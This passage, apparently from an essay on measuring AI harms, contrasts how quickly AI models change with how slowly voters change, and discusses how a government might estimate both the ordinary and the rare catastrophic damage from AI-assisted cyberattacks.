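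AI models also change faster than voters do. A study of how voters in 2016 responded to headlines was still useful in 2020 because voters hadn't changed much. During the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that the researchers had to add partway through.

Cyberattacks fall between these extremes. Attackers already use AI, so investigators have incidents to count, and most attacks cause limited damage that people can repair. But one attack on a power grid or hospital network could do far more damage than thousands of ordinary ones, and the models are improving quickly. A government could track ordinary attacks much as researchers eventually tracked fake news, by comparing them with totals. It would need a separate estimate for the rare attack that shuts down a grid, because counts of smaller attacks can't provide one.
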